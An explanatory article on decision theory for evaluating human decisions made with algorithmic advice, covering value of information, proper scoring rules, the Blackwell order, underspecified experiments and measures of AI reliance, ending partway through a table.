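# When people make the best use of algorithmic advice, and how the value of that advice is measured

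## Decisions under uncertainty and the value of information

Algorithmic advice is a prediction or recommendation that a computer program gives to a person, who then decides what to do. For example, a weather app issues a rain alert, and the user decides whether to carry an umbrella. Doctors, lenders and lawyers use AI models in much the same way, but with higher stakes. Researchers compare people's decisions with the best decisions anyone could have made with the same information. They use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to define those best decisions and measure the value of the advice. Much of the recent work applying decision theory to AI advice comes from Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Jason Hartline at Northwestern University and Yifan Wu at Microsoft Research.

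### An umbrella and a rain alert

Suppose a commuter sees a rain alert on their phone before leaving home and must decide whether to take an umbrella. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the umbrella choice to introduce the parts of a decision problem. The payoffs below come from that paper, but the probabilities are illustrative.

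The *state* is the uncertain fact that determines how well the decision turns out, here whether it rains. The commuter has two *actions*, taking the umbrella or leaving it. The *payoff function* scores each action in each state (some writers call it a scoring rule, a reward or a utility).

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | −100 |
| Take the umbrella | −50 | 0 |

Getting soaked is a loss of 100, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two combinations carry no loss. If the commuter at the door believes the probability of rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella has an average loss of 100*p*, and taking it has an average loss of 50(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1/3. This is the *decision threshold*, the probability at which the best action changes. The choice depends only on whether *p* is above or below 1/3, so a commuter who puts the chance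 of rain at 40% and one who puts it at 95% should both take the umbrella.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. This is the *prior*, the probability of rain before the commuter looks at any information. Since 0.3 is just under 1/3, a commuter who knows only the prior should leave the umbrella at home.

The alert is a *signal*, something correlated with the state that the commuter observes before deciding. Dark clouds and the commuter's own first hunch are signals too. Suppose the app issues an alert on 80% of rainy days and stays silent on 80% of dry ones. These rates and the prior determine the *joint distribution*, the probability of every combination of signal and state.

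| | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| No alert | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The *posterior* is the probability of rain once the commuter has seen the signal. Bayes' rule gives it by dividing the rain entry in the signal's row by the row's total. After an alert it is 0.24/0.38, or about 63%; after silence it is 0.06/0.62, or about 10%. The probability after an alert is well below 80% because dry days are more common than wet ones and so produce many false alarms.

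A *rational agent*, in the sense that matters here, is an imagined decision-maker who knows the whole joint distribution, updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. In symbols, with *a* for the action, *ω* for the state, *S* for the payoff function and *v* for the signal that turned up, the agent's choice is

$$a^*(v) = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[S(a,\omega)\mid v\right],$$

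where "arg max" picks out the action that makes the expectation largest. Averaging the resulting payoff over all the signals that might turn up gives the *rational benchmark*:

$$R(V) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[S(a,\omega)\mid v\right]\right].$$

An agent with no signal has to settle on one fixed action, and the best of these gives the *no-information baseline*:

$$R(\varnothing) = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[S(a,\omega)\right].$$

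The *value of information* is the gap between them, $R(V) - R(\varnothing)$.

Without the alert, the commuter does best by never carrying an umbrella. Getting wet on three days in ten gives a baseline expected cost of 30, compared with 35 for always carrying one. With the alert, a rational agent takes the umbrella only when it sounds. On 14% of days the alert is false and the agent carries the umbrella for nothing, which adds 0.14 × 50 = 7 to the expected cost. On 6% of days it rains without an alert, which adds 0.06 × 100 = 6. The expected cost is therefore 13, so the alert is worth 17. A perfect forecast would remove every cost and be worth 30, so this fairly ordinary alert provides a bit more than half the value of a perfect one.

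The agent carries an umbrella it doesn't need one day in seven, but none of those decisions is a mistake. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) also use an umbrella example in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that an experimenter should score a participant on whether the choice maximised the expected payoff given the forecast, and not mark it wrong because the simulated day turned out dry. The benchmark of 13 is likewise an average, so someone with the same alert can beat it over a lucky week, but nobody restricted to that alert can beat it on average.

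If the payoffs are in money and the commuter doesn't mind risk, 17 is also the most it could be worth paying for the alert. For people who do mind risk, the rise in expected utility and the highest price they should pay differ, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts have used both as definitions of the value of information. The practice of putting a number on the value of reducing uncertainty owes its name to Ronald Howard, an engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis. His 1966 paper *Information value theory* set out to calculate that number by combining the probabilities in a decision with its economics.

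### Why free information cannot hurt a rational agent

The value of information is positive for the commuter, and it can never be negative for a rational agent who pays nothing for the signal. A person with an alert has four possible policies. Following the alert costs 13 on average, and doing the opposite costs 52. Leaving the umbrella every day costs 30, and taking it every day costs 35. These last two were the person's only options before the app existed, so the signal adds policies and removes none. As Savage (1972) writes in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, "the person is free to ignore the observation."

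Skyrms gives the short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*, and the commuter's numbers illustrate it. Each cell below shows how much taking an action on the days with a given signal contributes to the overall average payoff.

| | Leave | Take | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | −24 | −7 | −7 |
| No alert | −6 | −28 | −6 |
| Total | −30 | −35 | −13 |

Without the signal, the agent adds up each column and chooses the better total, −30. With it, the agent chooses the better entry in each row and then adds them, which gives −13. Choosing row by row never produces a lower sum than choosing one column for all rows. The sums are equal only when a single action is at least as good as the others after every signal, in which case the information cannot improve the decision.

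In Savage's worked example, a shopper can buy zero to three pounds of grapes whose quality may be poor, fair or excellent. On the prior alone, the best purchase is one pound, with an expected utility of 1. The shopper may first taste a few grapes, which leaves one of five impressions. A policy assigns one of the four purchases to each impression, so there are 1,024 possible policies. Under the best one, the shopper buys nothing after the worst impression and three pounds after the best. Its expected utility is about 1.26, so the taste is worth 0.26. Knowing the quality for certain would raise the expected utility to 2.

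Several people have discovered this result. Skyrms takes the proof from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. He adds that Savage had already proved a form of it and that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes a neglected 1931 forerunner of Good's argument.

The result that free information never lowers expected utility depends on conditions that Skyrms lists. Observing something must not change it. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it to make sure. The agent must also be certain of updating correctly and then choosing the best action. Finally, the information must be free in every respect, including its effect on the person who learns it. Savage describes a sick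 person with excellent medical care who could find out whether the illness is fatal, but might sensibly decline because knowing would spoil whatever time remained. Even a glance at a phone takes attention, which the umbrella calculation leaves out.

Of the theorem's conditions, choosing well matters most for advice to real people. A commuter who distrusts the app so much that they do the opposite of what it suggests loses 52 on average, 22 more than someone who has never seen an alert. Information can therefore hurt people, but under the theorem it can't hurt someone who makes the best possible use of it.

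### Scoring a stated probability

Many experiments ask participants for the probability of rain instead of whether to take the umbrella. The action is then a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff function must be chosen carefully because a bad one rewards people for reporting a probability they don't believe.

An obvious way to score a probability forecast is to penalize the forecaster by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry as 0. A forecaster who believes rain is 63% likely and says so expects a penalty of about 0.47, but announcing 100% would reduce the expected penalty to 0.37. Under this rule the best report is always 0 or 1, unless the belief is exactly one half. An experimenter who took the reports at face value would therefore conclude that people are extremely overconfident.

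Squaring the distance repairs this. If *q* is the forecaster's real belief and *p* the report, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term is out of the forecaster's hands, and the first is zero only when the report equals the belief. Honesty at 63% now costs 0.23 on average and the exaggerated 100% costs 0.37. A payoff function with this property, where reporting one's true belief scores best on average, is a *proper scoring rule*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the quadratic rule to Brier, who devised it in 1950 so that forecasters could not game their scores, and credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea in 1956. (They write scores as penalties, where low is good. Flipping the sign turns them into payoffs.)

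The umbrella problem also gives a proper scoring rule. The commuter reports only a probability of rain, a rational agent acts on it, and the commuter receives the agent's payoff. That is the payoff from taking the umbrella if the report is above 1/3, and from leaving it if the report is below. An honest report therefore has at least as high an expected payoff as a dishonest one. Hullman and colleagues show that this construction works for every payoff function, so researchers can move between decisions and beliefs without changing the theory.

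But the rules differ in which errors they penalize. Under the umbrella rule, reports of 35% and 99% score the same, while reporting 32% instead of 35% can mean a soaking. The quadratic rule treats 32% and 35% as nearly the same and 35% and 99% as far apart. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to suit the use. The value of a signal also depends on the rule. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster with no information expects a penalty of 0.21, and one with the 80% alert expects about 0.14. The alert therefore captures about a third of the value of perfect foresight, compared with more than half when the payoffs were soakings and umbrellas, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

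### When one source beats another in every decision

Although a signal's value depends heavily on the decision, it is sometimes possible to rank one signal above another without specifying the decision. In the *Blackwell order*, one signal ranks above another if it is worth at least as much to a rational agent in every decision problem, whatever the actions and payoffs. The order is named after the statistician David Blackwell, who studied it in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and credited the definition to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

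An equivalent test makes the definition usable without checking every possible decision problem. The modern statement, in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), is that the first signal ranks above the second exactly when the second is a *garbling* of the first. This means that someone who sees only the first signal, and knows nothing more about the state, could produce the second by some process that may include chance.

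Suppose an app copies the 80% alert but reverses it at random a quarter of the time. The copy is right on 65% of days (0.8 × 0.75 plus 0.2 × 0.25). Anyone with the original could produce the copy by tossing two coins and reversing the alert when both land heads, so the copy is never more useful than the original for any decision. The copy lowers the commuter's expected cost only to 22.75.

It is easy to believe that adding noise to a signal cannot make it more useful. The converse is surprising, because it says that if one signal is at least as good as another in every decision, the worse signal can be built from the better one. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this for problems with two states, such as rain or dry, and wrote that the general case was unknown. By 1953 Sherman and Stein had proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell,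 1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

Most pairs of signals that make different kinds of error can't be ranked in general, because which one is more valuable depends on the decision. Suppose a second app never misses rain but also issues an alert on half of all dry days. For the ordinary commuter it is worse than the 80% alert, because it cuts the expected cost from 30 to 17.5, a saving of 12.5, while the 80% alert saves 17. If the commuter is carrying an irreplaceable manuscript, so that a soaking costs 1,000, the decision threshold drops to about 5%. When the 80% app gives no alert, the chance of rain is still 10%, so this commuter takes the umbrella every day and the app is worth nothing. When the second app gives no alert, the day is certain to be dry, so the commuter can leave the umbrella at home on 35% of days, which saves 17.5. A developer who reported only which app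 was more accurate would not help this commuter choose between them.

If the phone also displays the radar data from which the app computes its alert, the alert is a garbling of that data, and a rational agent who has studied the data gains nothing from the alert. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove the corresponding result for explanations of an AI's predictions. An explanation that software computes from the case and the prediction adds nothing for a rational agent who already has both, so it can help only readers who fall short of that ideal. Readers usually do, just as few people can interpret raw radar data when they are about to leave home.

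### What the rational agent is for

The rational agent is a standard of measurement, not a description of people, and it is useful whether or not people resemble it. Savage laid its foundations by deriving expected-utility maximisation from a handful of postulates about consistent preference. A person who obeys them chooses as though attaching probabilities to states and utilities to consequences, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Savage thought the postulates were "crude and shallow" as a prediction of behaviour, and that their main use was "to police my own decisions for consistency". Later evidence has supported his caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* describes a steady run of experimental challenges, starting in the mid-1960s, to expected utility as an account of actual choice.

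Savage also doubted that anybody could apply the theory to life as a whole. He wrote that people cannot plan even a picnic by listing every state of the world and every possible policy, and that in practice they reason about small, artificially simple worlds. The umbrella problem is one of these. It has an exact answer because somebody decided in advance that only rain matters and that getting soaked is twice as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly. In many real programmes, by contrast, nobody has written the payoffs down.

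Once someone has specified a problem, the standard can measure how far people fall short of making the best use of AI advice. If commuters with the alert have an average loss of 20, they have gained 10 of the 17 points available, a shortfall of 7. This raises the questions of when a person can reach the standard at all and why people fall short of it.

Hullman and colleagues group the possible explanations by the step at which the loss occurs. The person may start from the wrong prior, fail to take in the signal, update wrongly on it, or hold the right belief and still choose a poor action. Misunderstanding the task may cause any of these errors. The size of an error is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A commuter who mistakes the app's 80% accuracy for an 80% chance of rain has updated badly, but still takes the umbrella only after an alert, so the error does no harm. Another commuter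 correctly puts the chance of rain at 10% when there is no alert, but carries the umbrella anyway to be safe. This commuter incurs a loss of 35 and would have done better without the app.

Suppose a commuter believes that it rains on only 10% of days. An alert raises this commuter's estimate of the chance of rain to about 31%, just below the threshold for taking an umbrella. The commuter therefore never takes one, the cost stays at 30, and all 17 points are lost, even though the commuter applied Bayes' rule correctly and chose the best action given the resulting belief. Whether this is bad judgement depends on what the commuter had been told about how often it rains, which the payoffs don't record. With no such information, 10% may have been a reasonable guess.

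## What a person must be told before a best choice exists

The commuter who underestimated how often it rains was at fault only if someone had told them the true figure. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) apply the same principle to experiments in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, the published version of their 2024 preprint. Researchers can fault a participant's decision only if a rational agent with the same information could have identified the best one. Otherwise participants have to guess what the problem is, and researchers can't tell whether a participant decided badly or made a good decision about a different problem.

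### What participants need to know

Participants need to know which actions they can take, which states are possible, what payoff each action earns in each state, and enough about the joint distribution to work out a posterior.

The joint distribution is the hardest thing to convey to participants. If the signal is a trustworthy probability, such as a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, they can act on it without a prior. If it is only an alert or a prediction, they also need the prior and some idea of how often that signal appears in each state. An AI model may use dozens of features, and nobody could memorise the probability of every combination. Hullman and colleagues suggest showing participants a sample of past cases with the AI's predictions and the true outcomes. Participants should then be judged against what a rational agent could learn from that sample, which may be less than the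 researchers know. Feedback after each decision also helps, but participants learn very little from a single outcome, so they need many rounds before their beliefs settle.

The rule covers only experiments in which researchers judge decisions against some true state, so it doesn't cover, for example, a study of how people feel about music recommendations.

### Booking a flight on an AI's warning

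The paper's main example is a traveller deciding whether to book a flight that may run late. The payoffs could be in dollars.

| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

If the chance of a delay is *p*, booking has an expected payoff of 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p*, and not booking has one of −0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p*. Booking is better when

$$0.5 - 1.5p > -0.5 + 1.3p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{1}{2.8} \approx 0.36.$$

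Hullman and colleagues then imagine a flawed study. Participants look at 20 flights, each with its details, an AI's prediction and the AI's confidence. They learn that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights run late. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. Half of them also see an explanation of each prediction. This group follows the AI's wrong predictions more often, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

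But an accuracy of 80% is compatible with very different chances of delay. Each row below describes 100 flights and an AI that predicts 80 of them correctly. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column uses the payoffs in the table above.

| | Late flights | Warnings on late flights | Warnings on punctual flights | Chance of delay after a warning | Best choice after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
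| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | Don't book |
| B | 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% | Book |
| C | 15 | 15 | 20 | 43% | Don't book |
| D | 15 | 5 | 10 | 33% | Book |

A traveller who knows only the AI's accuracy can't tell whether they are in A or B, where the best choices are opposite. (They are also opposite under the imagined study's equal penalties, which put the decision threshold at 50%.) Telling the traveller how often flights run late would often be enough to determine the best choice, but not always. In both C and D, 15% of flights are late, but the best choices differ because the AI in C makes only false alarms, while the AI in D also misses delays.

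The confidence figure doesn't give the study's participants enough information to determine the best choice. Suppose the AI reports 80% confidence for each of 100 flights and predicts 80 of them correctly, as it should. It predicts delays for 20 flights, of which 6 are delayed, and predicts that the other 80 will be on time, of which 74 are. A traveller who sees a delay warning with "80% confidence" then faces a 30% chance of delay and should book.

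Hullman and colleagues describe the flaw as a confidence that is conditional on the flight's features but not on the prediction. This matters because developers can check confidence figures only over groups of cases, and a group can mix warnings with all-clears. If a figure were right for each exact set of features, it would normally be right for each prediction too, because an AI's prediction normally follows from the features. The remedy is to report how often a warning with that confidence is right, and to tell participants that the number means this.

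Without that information, the conclusion about over-reliance doesn't follow, because participants who acted on the AI's wrong warnings may have been making the best choice given a reasonable guess about delays.

### Paying people by one rule and judging them by another

A payoff function also determines what researchers can infer from a choice, because it fixes the range of beliefs for which each action is best. Under the flight payoffs, a sensible traveller who declines to book must believe the chance of delay is above 36%, whereas under a rule that only counts correct guesses, the same choice implies a belief that it is above 50%.

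Suppose researchers pay participants by the flight payoffs but grade them on accuracy. A participant who thinks the chance of delay is 40% expects to gain 0.02 by declining and lose 0.10 by booking, so they decline. If the 40% is right, 60% of these flights leave on time, and the researchers record an error for each one. The participant then appears biased towards predicting delays, even though declining had the higher expected payoff.

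A flat fee makes the mismatch worse because every answer earns the same, so no answer is a mistake for someone who cares only about the money. The one safe way to mix rules is to pay people for stating probabilities, using a proper scoring rule. Researchers can then apply those probabilities to whatever decision they want to study.

Even a clearly stated payoff function may not give participants a real choice. In another imagined study, participants see election forecasts and earn 25 cents whenever their assigned candidate wins a simulated election. Before each election they decide whether to vote. Voting is free and the simulation ignores their votes, so they earn the same whether they vote or stay at home. The researchers still conclude that an animated chart leads to better voting decisions, because the people who saw it responded most to how close the race was. Hullman and colleagues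 show that charging 25 cents to vote would create a best choice, but that choice is never to vote, so the experiment would measure how many participants were confused.

### Four travellers who make the same mistake

Once a problem has a best answer, researchers can ask at which step a participant who missed it went wrong. Hullman and colleagues name the loss at each of the four steps. Suppose half of all flights run late, as in row A, and the AI predicts that a particular flight will be on time, which lowers its chance of delay to 20%. Booking now has an expected payoff of 0.20 and declining has one of −0.24, but four travellers still decline.

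One of them believes that 80% of flights run late, so even after a correct update they put the chance of delay at 50%. This is *prior loss*. Another doesn't notice the AI's prediction and stays at 50%, which is *receiver loss*. A third notices it and knows how reliable it is, but lowers the estimate only to 40%, which is *updating loss*. The last arrives at the correct 20% but then declines out of habit or presses the wrong button. This is *optimisation loss*, which also covers lapses from fatigue and response scales that distort people's intended answers.

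All four choices look the same in the data and lose the same 0.44. A fifth traveller might decline because they misread the instructions and think the aim is to avoid delays no matter what. So any test for a particular bias also tests whether participants understood the task.

### Recalibrating what people did

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, separate some of these losses using only participants' answers and the true states. They treat each answer as a signal to a hypothetical rational agent, who can't see what the participant saw but knows how often each answer goes with each state. The agent picks the best action for each answer. The agent's average payoff, which they call the calibrated behavioural score, measures how much information the answers contain, however badly the participant used it.

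If *B* is the participant's own average payoff, $R_B$ the recalibrated one and $R_V$ the rational benchmark, the total shortfall splits in two:

$$R_V - B = (R_V - R_B) + (R_B - B).$$

Wu and colleagues call the first part belief loss. It is the value of the information missing from the answers, and the later paper treats it as receiver loss. The second part is optimisation loss, which here also includes faulty updating.

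In their example, a person decides each night whether to salt a car park. The forecast low is always 5°C, but some forecasts are more certain than others, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. Failing to salt on a freezing night costs 100 and salting needlessly costs 10, so salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above about 9%. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which costs 7.96 a night on average. Someone who reads the forecasts perfectly salts on the two riskier kinds of night and reduces the average cost to 5.69, so the forecasts are worth 2.27 a night. A chart that showed only the expected temperature would be worth nothing, because that temperature is the same every night.

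Three imaginary participants illustrate the method.

| Participant | Average payoff | After recalibration | Belief loss | Optimisation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never salts | −7.96 | −7.96 | 2.27 | 0 |
| Salts every night | −9.20 | −7.96 | 2.27 | 1.24 |
| Salts only on the two safer kinds of night | −11.48 | −5.69 | 0 | 5.79 |

The participant in the last row tells the risky nights from the safe ones without error but scores worst, because they salt on the safe nights instead of the risky ones. An agent watching this person would do the opposite and reach the benchmark. The participant who never salts scores better but has learned nothing from the chart. A clearer chart might help that participant, while the one in the last row needs the decision explained.

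The method works poorly on yes-or-no questions. If a participant already beats the no-information baseline on such a question, recalibration can't improve the score, so the measured optimisation loss is zero whatever the participant believed. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using finer response scales or asking for probabilities.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to two award-winning experiments. In one, by Kale, Kay and Hullman, participants studied charts of predicted scores in a fantasy sports game and decided whether to pay for a new player. They also estimated the probability that the team would score more with the player than without. Their decisions earned close to the benchmark. Acting on their stated probabilities would have earned them considerably less, but recalibration recovered much of the difference. Participants had apparently taken in much of the information but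 struggled to express it as a probability. Wu and colleagues suspect this was because of the question they were asked, since the charts made the chance of winning easier to read than the probability they had to estimate. That is plausible, but recalibration can't confirm it, because it can locate a loss without identifying the cause.

In the other experiment, Fernandes and colleagues had participants use displays of predicted bus arrivals to choose when to go to the stop. They reported that with one of the best displays, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the optimal payoff. But the no-information baseline was also high. Someone who ignored the display and always went at the same well-chosen time would have averaged between 90% and 96% of the optimal payoff, depending on the scenario. After recalibration, Wu and colleagues attributed more of the loss to choosing badly than to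 misreading the displays.

Wu and colleagues also count the effects of a missing prior as "optimisation loss". If an experimenter withheld a prior that participants needed, the experimenter caused part of their apparent failure to choose well. For AI advice, members of the same group later divided the loss into one part due to how often people follow the advice and another due to how well they pick the cases in which to follow it.

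### A review of 46 experiments

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions to find out how often researchers give participants a solvable problem. They sampled the studies, nearly all from 2018 to 2021, from an existing survey. Seven dealt with perceptions or tastes. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, for example that participants relied too much or too little on the AI.

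Only 7 of the 39 studies gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in every condition. Another 3 did so in some conditions, 25 gave too little information, and 4 did not report enough detail to tell. Seven studies judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay, and 14 paid a flat fee. According to the coding sheet in the paper's appendix, only four studies both gave enough information in every condition and judged participants by the rule that determined their pay.

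Some researchers told participants the AI's accuracy on test data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. Others graded participants against 100% accuracy, which even a rational agent could not have reached. The 25 studies that fell short include *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reported that making people think harder about AI advice reduced their over-reliance on it.

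The counts depend on judgement. Two coauthors divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones. In an earlier version of the paper, 6 of 35 relevant studies passed. The current count is 10 of 39, and many studies would have to be miscoded for the true count to be a majority.

Nobody appears to have repeated the review on newer experiments, though two reviews from 2026 partly overlap with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) covers 22 studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025, that measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen report how often the final decision was correct, and 13 report over-reliance, meaning agreement with advice that turned out to be wrong. Both measures score decisions in hindsight. If half of all flights run late and the AI is right 80% of the time about late and punctual flights alike, a rational traveller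 with no other information follows every prediction, including every wrong one, and so gets the worst possible score for over-reliance.

In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed how researchers paid crowdworkers in 97 papers published up to November 2023. Of the 88 papers that described the payments, 41 mentioned base pay and no bonus. Eight of the 97 did not mention incentives. Only 5 discussed how the researchers had explained the payment scheme to participants, though Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that others may have explained it without reporting this. All 97 papers predate the preprint by Hullman, Kale and Hartline, so the counts can't show whether its argument has changed practice.

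### Objections and replies

Some researchers leave the payoffs or base rates vague on purpose. People bring their own goals and experience to real decisions, so letting them do the same in an experiment can seem more realistic. Jessica Hullman rejects this in a blog post about the preprint, arguing that people's goals in an experiment differ from their goals outside it. Someone judging 20 imaginary flights for $10 has no important event to get to, as someone booking a real flight may have. If each participant fills the gaps differently, the researchers collect answers to many different problems, and they have no reason to think this mixture resembles the one people face outside the experiment.

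Vagueness is also unfair to participants. A researcher who relies on participants' background knowledge marks them down, and may cut their pay, for not sharing the researcher's assumptions. A better way to use what a participant knows is to ask for their prediction before revealing the AI's, and to treat the participant's prediction as another signal in the joint distribution. The participant's task is then to choose between the two predictions.

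This seems right for judgments of bias, but it is awkward for studies of professionals. Doctors are supposed to know how common a disease is, so an experimenter who tells them is no longer testing that part of their expertise. Researchers may reasonably want to test it, but they should then report a poor result as a wrong prior, not as misuse of the AI.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that giving people a clear set of values to aim at can narrow their behaviour in harmful ways. Hullman and colleagues reply that variation caused by unclear instructions is poor evidence of what people value. Researchers who want to learn what people value can study that first, then give the resulting payoff function to new participants in a second experiment.

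Participants may also not respond to incentives at all. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with chatbots' help, average accuracy on mathematics questions was only slightly higher with incentives in 19 of 27 comparisons. Kaur and colleagues cite one experiment in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the size of the stakes had no effect on trust.

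Weak effects are unsurprising when so little money depends on the choices. Wu and colleagues calculate the stakes for the car park, supposing that participants receive $1 per decision minus a cent for each point lost. Perfect use of the forecast raises expected pay from 92 cents to just over 94. In the bus experiment, perfect use of the displays was worth less than 30 cents over 40 decisions. Wu and colleagues suggest subtracting from everyone's pay an amount that any participant would earn anyway, so that a larger share of the rest depends on the choices. Hullman and colleagues treat the effect of money as a side issue. In their view, participants need to know the payoff function even if it doesn't determine their pay, because otherwise they don't know what the researchers count as a good decision.

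Hullman and colleagues ask critics who reject expected utility as the standard to justify an alternative with the same rigour, and think that few alternatives have comparable foundations. Researchers who switched standards would still need to explain the problem to participants, because any standard that judges choices by their expected consequences requires people to know what the consequences are and how likely they are. When researchers are unsure of the payoff function, Guo and colleagues propose calculating a signal's value across a grid of possible payoff functions. This can show that one signal is more useful than another, but it doesn't justify faulting a participant who didn't know which payoff function applied.

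The argument doesn't invalidate randomised comparisons, as Hullman and colleagues concede. If researchers give an AI's recommendations to a random half of the participants and that half turns out more accurate, they can conclude that the AI caused the improvement, whatever anyone knew about the payoffs. But the result doesn't show that the other half decided badly. Similarly, making some of Buçinca's participants think harder may well have reduced how often they accepted wrong advice, but that doesn't show that the other participants accepted it too often.

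In a randomised experiment by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting words at random raised it by about 7. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment using a rational agent as a benchmark. They found that, without any highlighting, participants' judgements contained only about a fifth of the value that such an agent could have extracted from the reviews, which left plenty of room for almost any prompt to help.

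## Separating how often advice is followed from when it is followed

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but can fail in unusual scenes such as snow. Experienced photographers know this, so they override the camera in the snow and leave it alone elsewhere. A beginner might override it just as often but on the wrong pictures, and a count of how often each followed the camera would not show the difference.

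### Grading reliance in hindsight

By the most common definition, people rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this definition. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that researchers also consider people's first answers. These studies measure how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one, and how often people who began with the right answer resisted the AI's wrong one. This method is better because it excludes cases in which the person would have agreed with the AI anyway, but it still grades each choice by the true answer, which the person didn't know.

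Judging reliance by whether the advice proved correct can penalize the best available choice. A commuter who took an umbrella after a rain alert would be marked wrong if it stayed dry. Fok and Weld point out that this standard can also give opposite grades to identical decisions. Suppose two loan applications match in every detail and the AI predicts that neither borrower will default, but one repays and the other defaults. By this standard, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second.

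Fok and Weld propose grading the person's strategy instead. Reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's answer when, given what they know at the time, it is more likely to be right than their own.

Even a perfect grade in hindsight, for accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, is a poor measure of how good the decisions are. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let them tell when it is right. Both accept its right answers and classify the other images themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%.

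Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find a contradiction in how researchers use the hindsight standard. People helped by an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow its advice more. But researchers who count the errors may find that most came from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which suggests that people should follow it less.

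Most of a person's errors can come from over-relying on an AI even when they would do better by accepting all of its advice. For example, an AI might answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person might accept 83 of its right answers and 9 of its 10 wrong ones. The person then gets 84 questions right, including the one where they rejected a wrong answer. Of their 16 errors, 9 come from accepting wrong answers (over-reliance) and 7 from rejecting right ones. They would have gotten 90 right by accepting every answer.

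Guo and colleagues also object that the hindsight standard counts all errors equally. If the AI has a 49% chance of being right and the person's own answer has a 51% chance, the choice between them hardly matters. If the AI's chance is 10%, following it is a serious mistake. When the AI turns out to be wrong, the standard records the same error in both cases.

### A choice between two answers

To avoid these problems, Guo and colleagues turn the original question into a choice between two advisers, a human who answers without help and an AI. A decision-maker sees the case and both answers, submits one of them, and receives the payoff it earns. The human adviser and the decision-maker are usually the same person, before and after seeing the AI's answer.

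The *reliance level* is how often the decision-maker submits the AI's answer when the two answers differ:

$$\gamma = \Pr\left[\text{submits the AI's answer} \mid \text{the answers differ}\right].$$

When a person's own answer matches the AI's, their final choice doesn't show whether they relied on the AI. When the answers differ, a person over-relies on the AI if they choose its answer more often than a rational agent would, and under-relies if they choose it less often.

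The framework compares four average payoffs.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{single}}$ | Single-adviser baseline | The better of always submitting the human's answer and always submitting the AI's |
| $R$ | Rational benchmark | What a rational agent earns by choosing the better adviser case by case |
| $R_\gamma$ | Benchmark at the person's reliance level | What a rational agent earns if it must follow the AI as often as the person did |
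| $B$ | Actual payoff | What the person earned |

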